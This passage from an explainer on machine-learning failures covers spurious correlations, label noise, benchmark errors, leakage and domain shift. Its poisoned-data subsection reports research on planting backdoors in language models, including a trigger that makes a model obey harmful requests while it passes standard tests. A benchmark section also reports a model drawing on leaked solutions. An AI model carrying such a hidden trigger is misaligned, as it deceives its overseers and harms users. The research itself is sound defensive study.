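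In the standard version of Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, because classifying by background gets 240 training pictures wrong. But a large network can rely on the background for most pictures and memorise the exceptions. In one run by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary network classified every training picture correctly but got only 60.0 percent accuracy on the worst of the four test groups.

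Neural networks tend to favour simple patterns, such as a background, over complicated ones, such as the shape of an animal, even when both predict the label equally well. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It can lead to shortcut learning, a broader term for learning a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied simplicity bias with pictures made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks used only the digit and scored 0 percent on the worst group of test pictures in which the halves conflicted. When the digit matched the label in only 99 percent of the training pictures, the networks learned the bottom half well.

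The networks that scored zero had often learned something about the bottom half too. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of the last convolutional layer, just before the final decision. This classifier recovered the right answer with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or truck. A network can therefore score zero either because it doesn't use a feature it has learned or because it has hardly learned the feature.

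Training settings also affect accuracy on the worst group, even when the data are the same. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same Waterbirds pictures three times, always minimising the average loss but changing the settings. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0 percent with standard settings, 21.3 percent with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7 percent after a single pass over the data. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8 and 97.3 percent.

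The training data are still part of the explanation for the failure. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on a balanced version of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird only half the time, it scored 91.9 percent on its worst group. Simplicity bias does little damage when the simple feature doesn't predict the label. The original training set made it possible to classify most birds by background, and the training method led the network to do so.

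### Repairs in three places

Engineers can repair the Waterbirds failure by changing the data, the loss or the weights.

The simplest change to the data is to show the network each of the four groups equally often during training, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.7 to 88.0 percent in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6 percent for reweighting the groups. A more drastic approach is to discard pictures until the groups are the same size. This leaves at most 224 of the original 4,795 pictures, because the smallest group has only 56, yet Kirichenko and colleagues list a score of 89.1 percent for it.

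The second repair changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, to which 56 pictures out of 4,795 contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

Here $g$ is one of the four groups, $\hat{P}_g$ is the training data in that group, and $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. In practice the training program keeps a multiplier for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that pictures from that group change the weights more. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4 percent accuracy on the worst group this way.

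Changing the loss was not enough on its own. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO reached only 76.9 percent. It worked well when combined with a stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping, which both keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly, although these same measures made ordinary training worse.

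For the third repair, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then replaced only the last layer with one fitted to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers still responded to backgrounds, but the new last layer gave those responses less influence. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent.

| Training | What changes | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
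|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2019 experiments | Nothing | 63.7 | 97.0 |
| Ordinary, 2022 experiments | Nothing | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| Groups shown equally often | Data | 88.0 | 95.1 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Data | 89.1 | Not given |
| Group DRO | Loss | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| New last layer | Weights | 92.9 | 94.2 |

The two baselines differ by 11 points, so small gaps between the repairs are weak evidence that one is better than another. Every repair with a reported average also lowers that average, because the background helps the model on pictures that resemble the training set.

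The data, the loss and the weights are less separate than they appear in the table. Showing a group more often has much the same effect as multiplying its loss, so it could count as a change to either the data or the loss. The new last layer is a change to the weights, but it depends on balanced data that the first round of training did not use. We can't locate the fault just from the fact that all three repairs work on the same failure.

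They also all depend on someone knowing that the background is the problem, though approximate knowledge can still help. Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the unwanted cue was gender. They replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four distracting attributes, such as glasses. Accuracy on the worst group was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent using gender labels and 37.8 percent under ordinary training.

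A high score on the worst group does not prove the model has stopped using the cue, either. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the last-layer repair on photographs of skin lesions, where the unwanted cue was a patch visible in some pictures. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

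### Large pretrained models

The Waterbirds networks had only a few thousand pictures for their task. Models trained on huge collections of images and text from the web can also score poorly on Waterbirds, even though those collections show birds in all sorts of places. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, can classify a picture with no further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". On the worst Waterbirds group, one version of CLIP scored 54.2 percent and a larger one scored 26.5 percent, according to *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025). *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports 51.3 percent for another version and 50.9 percent for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type.

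For models trained on web-sized collections, it is hard to check even whether the correlation is present in the training data. Researchers can count the four groups in Waterbirds, but labelling every possible cue in a web-sized collection is impractical, so they have to infer the correlation from the model's behaviour.

Zaazou and Thomas also found a repair that needs no counterexamples in the task's data. They paste a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the model's internal representations of these pictures, so that the effects of the different backgrounds largely cancel out. Then they train the model to produce that average for the object on any background. A simple classifier trained on top of the repaired model scored over 90 percent on the worst group, even when its Waterbirds training set contained no mismatched pictures. A control model trained on the same pasted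 pictures with an ordinary loss did worse, so the extra pictures account for only part of the gain.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waterbirds is no longer a hard test for multimodal language models, and tests them for spurious correlations in ordinary photographs. For each object, a language model listed things that often appear near it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each one. The researchers then asked the model under test whether the object was in the picture. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0 percent of the time when an item that often appears near them was visible and 67.6 percent when it was missing. Models also reported objects that were absent. Among pictures without a fire hydrant, Llama-3.2 reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

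For each object, Hosseini and colleagues kept the companion that produced the largest gap, so these figures are for the worst cue they found, not a typical one. Photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons. But the gaps were larger than a random ranking would produce, and they appeared in all five models tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an open umbrella that led the model to say it was raining on a sunny day. They then generated new pictures with and without each cue, and kept the cue only if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse when it was present. This left 124 cues. On the original questions, all 15 models tested scored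 below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 got 29.0 percent, compared with 85.5 percent on ordinary questions from the same sources.

The questions were developed from GPT-4o's mistakes, so low scores were partly to be expected, and we can learn little from the 124 cues about how often such mistakes happen. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The attempts to fix the problem are more informative. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score from 16.1 to 41.9 percent. Further training on the generated pictures raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2 to 78.4 percent on cues that were not in that training, but its overall performance fell by 14 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its ordinary accuracy.

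*SPELUNKA* (October 2026) still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations, and calls identifying the ones a model has learned an ongoing challenge. Most existing methods look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined task. General-purpose models often have no such task to score, and the methods are then of little use.

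## Corrupted training and test data

Corrupted data differ from a reference, such as the true label or the intended measurement, and the reference depends on the kind of corruption. A spurious correlation, by contrast, can exist in a dataset whose records are all accurate.

| Kind of corruption | What the data depart from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | The true label | An annotator sometimes presses the wrong key |
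| Systematic label errors | The true label | Annotators often label tigers as cheetahs |
| Damaged inputs | The intended measurement or question | A question about a curve lacks the curve's equations |
| Leakage | The rule that training must not use test information | The same scan appears in both sets |
| Poisoning | The data as they were before someone tampered with them | An attacker plants documents on the public web |

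Leakage fits the definition least well, because every leaked record may be accurate and an engineer has to compare two sets to find the fault. But the engineer still has an explicit rule to check. Poisoning is defined by intent, so it can overlap with the other kinds, as when an attacker uses wrong labels or damaged inputs.

### Random label errors

Suppose a model classifies inputs as positive or negative. Let $p$ be the probability that a given input's true label is positive. Even without labelling mistakes, $p$ can be strictly between 0 and 1. For example, two patients with the same symptoms may have different diseases. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on average predicts "positive" whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

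Now let each training label flip with probability $\eta$, whatever its class. An observed positive is either a true positive that did not flip or a true negative that did, so the probability of seeing a positive label is

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = (1-2\eta)p + \eta$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\eta$ is below one half, $\tilde{p}$ and $p$ are on the same side of 0.5, so the best classifier is unchanged. For example, with 30 percent of labels flipped, a case with $p = 0.7$ has $\tilde{p} = 0.58$, and "positive" is still the better answer.

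*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general result, in which the flip rate can vary between inputs, provided that it doesn't depend on the true class and stays below one half everywhere. The limit is higher with more classes. According to *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), it is $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes, almost 90 percent of the labels could be wrong, because the right label would still be the most common one for inputs whose class is clear.

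These results describe what a suitable learner can achieve with unlimited data. With limited data, noise reduces accuracy. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error (its error above that of the best classifier) on the true labels is at most $1/(1-2\eta)$ times its excess error on the noisy labels. That factor is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30 percent and 10 at 45 percent. In the birds-and-dogs experiment, flipping even 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy.

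The effect of wrong training labels also depends on the learning method. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two overlapping clouds of points, with 90 percent of the points in one class, and flipped 30 percent of the training labels. As the training set grew, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, two common methods, came close to the best possible error rate of 7.0 percent. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it draws its boundary from the average position and size of each labelled class, and flipping distorts both by moving many points from the large class into the small one. With unlimited data, linear discriminant analysis would miss about 84 percent of the rare class, compared with 54 percent for the best possible classifier.

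Flipped labels change the probabilities a model learns, even when they leave the best yes-or-no answer unchanged. Suppose a doctor wants to examine every patient whose risk of a disease is at least 10 percent. If 30 percent of labels are flipped, a patient with a 10 percent risk appears to have a 34 percent risk. The doctor would have to know the flip rate to choose the right threshold.

### Systematic label errors

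Suppose instead that only positives flip, at a rate of 0.4, perhaps because a clinic misses 40 percent of early cases and records those patients as healthy. Then

$$\tilde{p} = 0.6\,p$$

and $\tilde{p}$ reaches 0.5 only when $p$ reaches about 0.83. A patient with $p = 0.7$ probably has the disease, but $\tilde{p}$ is 0.42, so the labels teach the model to answer "healthy". More data of the same kind would only make the model learn this wrong answer more precisely.

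If half the patients have the disease, this process corrupts 20 percent of the labels, fewer than the 30 percent that did no lasting harm when the flips were random. The damage also depends on the task. If the symptoms always determined whether a patient had the disease, $p$ would always be 0 or 1, and these errors wouldn't change the best classifier either. We therefore can't predict failure just from knowing that labels are corrupted, or even from knowing what fraction are wrong.

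Someone who knows the flip rates can correct for them without relabelling anything. Here, dividing 0.42 by 0.6 recovers the true 0.7. When the rates are unknown, *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives conditions under which the noisy data still determine the true classes. Roughly, most labels must be correct, and the two classes must not be too similar.

Experiments on real data also suggest that mislabelling often does limited damage. *Data Quality Antipatterns for Software Analytics* (Bhatia, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict which parts of a program contain defects. Mislabelling had a statistically significant but negligible or small effect on performance. Class overlap, where examples of different classes have very similar features, sometimes had a medium or large effect. The two were hard to separate in practice, since 94 percent of the rows with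 more than one problem had both wrong labels and class overlap.

Since models can tolerate many errors, a fault in the data may go unnoticed for a long time. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and farming. They found that 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which data problems build up and cause harm later. Cascades often began when people defined or collected the data, and surfaced much later, sometimes after a model was in use. The figure may not hold elsewhere, but it shows why an engineer who examines only the model may miss the cause of a bug.

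### Errors in test sets

Wrong labels in a test set leave the model untouched. They change its score, and can make a correct prediction look like a failure.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a trained model to flag labels that conflicted with its predictions, then showed each flagged example to five paid online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

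| Dataset | Content | Wrong test labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85 |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12 |

The average over all ten was 3.3 percent, which is a lower bound because workers saw only flagged examples. Experts checked a random sample of ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged and judged 16 percent of the labels wrong. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate for ImageNet was closer to 20 percent. Most of the errors they found were systematic, and systematic errors can move a decision boundary.

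Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the images whose labels reviewers had corrected, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reproducing the annotators' systematic mistakes. The comparison may exaggerate this effect, because the corrections offered to reviewers came from the predictions of a network called ResNet-50, and this probably favoured models that behave like it.

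### Faulty questions and answer keys

Tests for language models have similar problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave the questions to several models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, faults in the data accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures.

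Faulty questions were often a bigger problem than wrong answers. In a sample of 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 badly written questions and corrected only one answer. One problem had ten cattle stalls at first and "the twenty stalls" later. They also discarded 352 of 600 questions about pictures, including one about whether a baby was wearing socks, because the picture didn't show enough to tell.

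Removing these faults also exposed real model failures. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model had to say what got full of ink. Most of the models tested in January 2025 answered incorrectly. Such mistakes had been easy to miss because developers tended to dismiss the last few errors on an old benchmark as noise.

Faulty items can also distort comparisons between models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second on GSM8K after revision. They also offer a way to find suspect questions without reading thousands of them. It relies on the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends only on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty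 $z_j$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so models with higher overall scores should do better on every question. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, the question may be flawed. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the questions flagged in this way had evident flaws. The method assumes that a benchmark measures one ability, so it can also flag sound questions when a benchmark mixes unrelated skills.

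More recent benchmarks are no cleaner. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check each question and answer, with help from several models. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but they could see the models' answers, which may have biased some revisions towards those answers.

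When models disagree with an answer key, the key is often right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited 998 cybersecurity questions for which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The key was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. In the other 107, either both answers were wrong or the result was uncertain. The questions were selected for disagreement, so these figures don't give the error rate of the whole benchmark.

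Many errors in answer keys come from automatic processes, which can repeat one mistake across many items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traced errors to mechanical labelling rules and to older datasets whose mistakes had been copied into new ones. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that code in a set of medical calculations counted one part of a coma score twice. It also found a physiologically impossible value that may have arisen because GPT-4 confused haemoglobin with albumin when extracting data from a patient's notes.

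In coding benchmarks, it can be hard to decide which part of an item is at fault. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and automatic tests check each solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

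We could call the tests too strict or the description incomplete, since changing either would remove the mismatch. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) assigns a defect to the instructions whenever it could belong to either the instructions or the answer key. This rule makes counts consistent, but the count of instruction defects then includes any that could also have been assigned to the answer key.

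OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while a review by software engineers found 249. The two reviews also differed on some of the categories, and the engineers more often gave one task several labels.

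### Leakage

Wrong answer keys often make models look worse than they are, whereas leakage usually makes them look better because their predictions draw on information from the test set or information that would not be available in real use.

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked solutions and faulty tests. Its tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version that introduced it. Leaked knowledge had helped the model pass a faulty test. Repairing only the tests might raise scores further, and removing only the leaked knowledge might lower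 them, so a fair score would require both repairs.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have collected cases from science in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024, their list included 41 papers that had found leakage in 30 fields, affecting 648 studies. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data are not properly separated | No separate test set; preparing both sets together; choosing features with both sets; duplicates |
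| The model uses features it should not have | Stand-ins for the answer |
| The test set does not represent the cases of interest | Training on data from after the test period; related records in both sets; biased sampling |

The number of affected studies shows that the problem is widespread, but it cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is in science generally, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Leakage means that a study's reported score does not support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

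Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses in four papers on predicting civil wars. Each paper had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one paper, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, some of the features were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four.

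The last group in the table overlaps with domain shift. Suppose researchers test a model only on patients from a large hospital but make claims about patients everywhere. The test distribution then differs from the one the claim is about, even if every record is correct and no test record has entered the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan call this leakage because it produces the same kind of false confidence, but an engineer would need new data from other hospitals to fix it, and separating the training and test sets more cleanly would not help.

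### Poisoned training data

Random errors can affect a large share of the labels without changing the best classifier, but a deliberate attack can succeed by corrupting a tiny share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise write normally.

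The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

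The mathematics of label noise helps explain why such a small share of poisoned examples is enough. Label errors leave the best classifier unchanged only if the error rate is below one half for every kind of input. The trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so nearly every example that contains it is poisoned. The error rate is therefore close to 100 percent for text with the trigger, though it is tiny over the whole dataset, and adding clean text without the trigger does little to change that.

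For the same reason, an ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal the fault. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined how well the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard tests.

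It's less clear how much this threatens models in use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples.

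Defenders can inspect training data, but a document may look harmless to someone who doesn't know the trigger. One model can also pass a trait to another through data that look clean.

### When experts disagree about the label

The cases so far had a reference to check the data against, even if checking took a lot of work. But competent people disagree about some labels, and these may have no reference.

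Suppose 58 percent of annotators call a comment abusive. In the formula for random errors, this could mean that $p$ is 0.58 and nobody made a mistake, or that $p$ is 0.7 and 30 percent of the labels were flipped. The labels fit both explanations equally well. Menon and colleagues define noise as uncertainty added by the labelling process, on top of any uncertainty in the task itself. The definition is clear, but applying it requires some knowledge of the labelling process or a better source of labels.

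In medicine, a later test may settle a disputed label. If two radiologists disagree about a shadow on a scan, a biopsy can show that one of them was wrong. The wrong label can then count as corrupted, even though the biopsy result was not available when the label was assigned.

Other labels record a preference, so no later test can settle whether they are correct. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a collection of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better one. It selected 450 suspicious pairs from a test set of 8,552 and asked three AI models to judge them. One model judged 191 labels wrong. At least two of the three agreed on 118 of these, and all three on only 38. Requiring all three to agree, instead of relying on that one model, therefore reduced the number of labels counted as corrupted by four-fifths. The models may also share preferences that the original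 annotators did not have.

Experts also disagree about apparently factual labels. When experts independently reviewed ImageNet pictures for Northcutt and colleagues, they agreed on 77 percent and settled the rest by discussion. Among the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the online workers had rejected, only 1,428 had a clear replacement. For the rest, the workers accepted two labels, accepted neither or reached no majority. The researchers excluded these cases from the corrected scores because nobody could say what the correct answer was.

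Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain items as a separate class and recorded why each was uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it. Experts could not agree on some items, and others needed unusual assumptions or outside references. This is better than labeling every item "correct" or "corrupt", because a model that disagrees with a disputed answer key has not clearly failed.

Even a disputed label can be corrupt in the narrower sense that it doesn't match the annotator's own judgement. For example, an annotator might judge a comment harmless but press the key for "abusive" by mistake. An engineer can check for such slips by asking the annotator again. To check whether the comment is abusive, the engineer would first have to choose whose judgement counts.

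## Domain shift

Domain shift, also called distribution shift, can make a model fail even when every record in its training data is correct.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the label. Their joint distribution gives the probability of each pairing of an input with a label, and we can factor it in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

In the factorization $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$, $P(X)$ is how often each kind of input occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. In $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$, $P(Y)$ is how common each label is, and $P(X\mid Y)$ describes what inputs with a given label look like. Researchers name the kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

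| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A hospital sees older patients, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | An outbreak makes pneumonia more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Possibly $P(X)$ | With a new treatment, patients with the same test results survive more often |

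*Drift Happens* (2026) uses similar definitions for changes over time and calls the last kind concept drift.

These kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a symptom appears in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy. The probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 50 percent, the probability becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80. The symptom is still as common within each group as before, so this is label shift. But $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, so it also meets the definition of concept shift.

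One way to name a shift is by the direction of causation. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) follows a convention that reserves "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label. In the outbreak, the disease causes the symptom, so it makes more sense to describe the shift in terms of $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$.

Identifying the kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. After an outbreak, an engineer can often adjust the network's output probabilities without changing the network itself, raising 0.31 to 0.80 in the example. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the same adjustment can do serious damage if the real change is a new scanner. A new scanner can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as an outbreak, so an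 engineer may not be able to tell from the outputs alone which has happened.

To tell them apart, Roschewitz and colleagues estimate how common the disease is in the new images, resample the old images to match, and compare the two sets again. If the images still differ, they conclude that covariate shift is present. The estimate comes from the model's own outputs, however, and a new scanner may have distorted those too. (Their paper prints a definition of label shift that holds $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed. The standard definition holds $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed. With $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed, $P(Y)$ could change only if $P(X)$ did, and label shift would be a case of covariate shift.)

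### Is shift a bug?

Domain shift can occur without any fault in the data, the model or the code. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) describes how a sound credit-risk model can perform worse because few people in its training data resemble the new applicants, even though the link between applicants' characteristics and default hasn't changed.

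Sometimes domain shift causes extra errors that no model could have avoided. Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong about 5 percent of young patients and 20 percent of old ones, because old patients more often have several illnesses with similar symptoms. If a hospital starts to see a larger share of old patients, the classifier's overall error rate rises, and retraining cannot lower it because the model has no defect to repair.

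If a better classifier for old patients exists, but the training set had too few old patients for the model to learn it, we could fairly call the training set defective for its new use, even though it may have been good for its original use.

An ordinary software fault can also cause the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel, based partly on how active they have been. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them probably will cancel. It may also fall because of a failed join, where the software doesn't correctly match rows in one table with rows in another. It then finds no activity for some users and fills in zero, although they are listening as much as ever.

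The recorded inputs can look the same whether users have changed or a join has failed. The engineer may need to retrain the model in the first case but should repair the join in the second. The failed join can also look like concept shift. It records many active users as having zero activity, so users with zero recorded activity cancel less often than before, even though the relationship between true activity and cancelling has not changed.

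Leest and colleagues measured what happens when an engineer assumes the wrong cause. Using real data with simulated changes, they tried two methods of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. Importance weighting gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which suits a changed population. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old labels, which suits a change in how the data are recorded. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

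| What had changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong or both changes happened together, the engineer would have done better to assume that nothing had changed. An engineer who detects a shift therefore still has to search for the fault.

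### Overlap with spurious correlation

Some researchers treat spurious correlation as a kind of domain shift. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) list it as one of three main causes of shift, along with selection bias and label shift. They define it as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. By this definition, the failures on Waterbirds, where the background stops matching the bird, count as both spurious correlation and domain shift.

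The kind of shift depends on what we count as the input. If $X$ is the whole photograph, a test set with many waterbirds in forests shows covariate shift, because such pictures were rare in training but their correct label is still "waterbird". If $X$ is only the background, the same test set shows concept shift, because a forest no longer predicts the type of bird well.

Like Bell and Wang, *Feature salience* (2026) does not treat reliance on a stable correlation as a problem in itself. The paper adds that shifts in features that cause the label can also harm a model. A drop in performance after a shift is therefore weak evidence that the model was using a spurious feature.

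A failure can need both a vulnerability in the model and a change in its inputs, as with the bird on the lawn. When several things have changed at once, engineers also want to know how much each one increased the error.

### Dividing a rise in error

Suppose a model is wrong about 5 percent of young patients and 20 percent of old ones, and 80 percent of patients are young. Its overall error is

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 20 = 8 \text{ percent}$$

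Later, only 40 percent of patients are young, and the error on old patients has risen to 30 percent because the relationship between their symptoms and their illnesses has changed. The overall error is now

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 30 = 20 \text{ percent}$$

We can divide the 12-point rise between the new mix of patients and the changed relationship by changing one at a time, but the split depends on which we change first. With the new mix and the old relationship, the error would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 percent, so changing the mix first assigns 6 points to the mix and the remaining 6 to the relationship. With the old mix and the new relationship, the error would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent, so changing the relationship first assigns 2 points to the relationship and the remaining 10 to the mix.

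The answers differ because each change increases the effect of the other. The error on old patients rose by 10 points, and their share of all patients rose by 40 points, so 10 × 0.4 = 4 points of the rise in overall error occur only when both changes happen. We attribute those 4 points to whichever change we make last.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every order. It gives the mix (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and the relationship (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. With $n$ changes, let $v(S)$ be the rise in error when only the changes in the set $S$ have happened. The share of change $i$ is

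$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the error that change $i$ adds once the changes in $S$ have happened. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in $S$ come before $i$.

The shares always add up to the total rise and don't depend on any one ordering of the changes. But they don't predict how much a repair will reduce the error. If engineers brought the error on old patients back to 20 percent, the overall error would drop by 6 points, from 20 to 14 percent, although the relationship's Shapley value is only 4.

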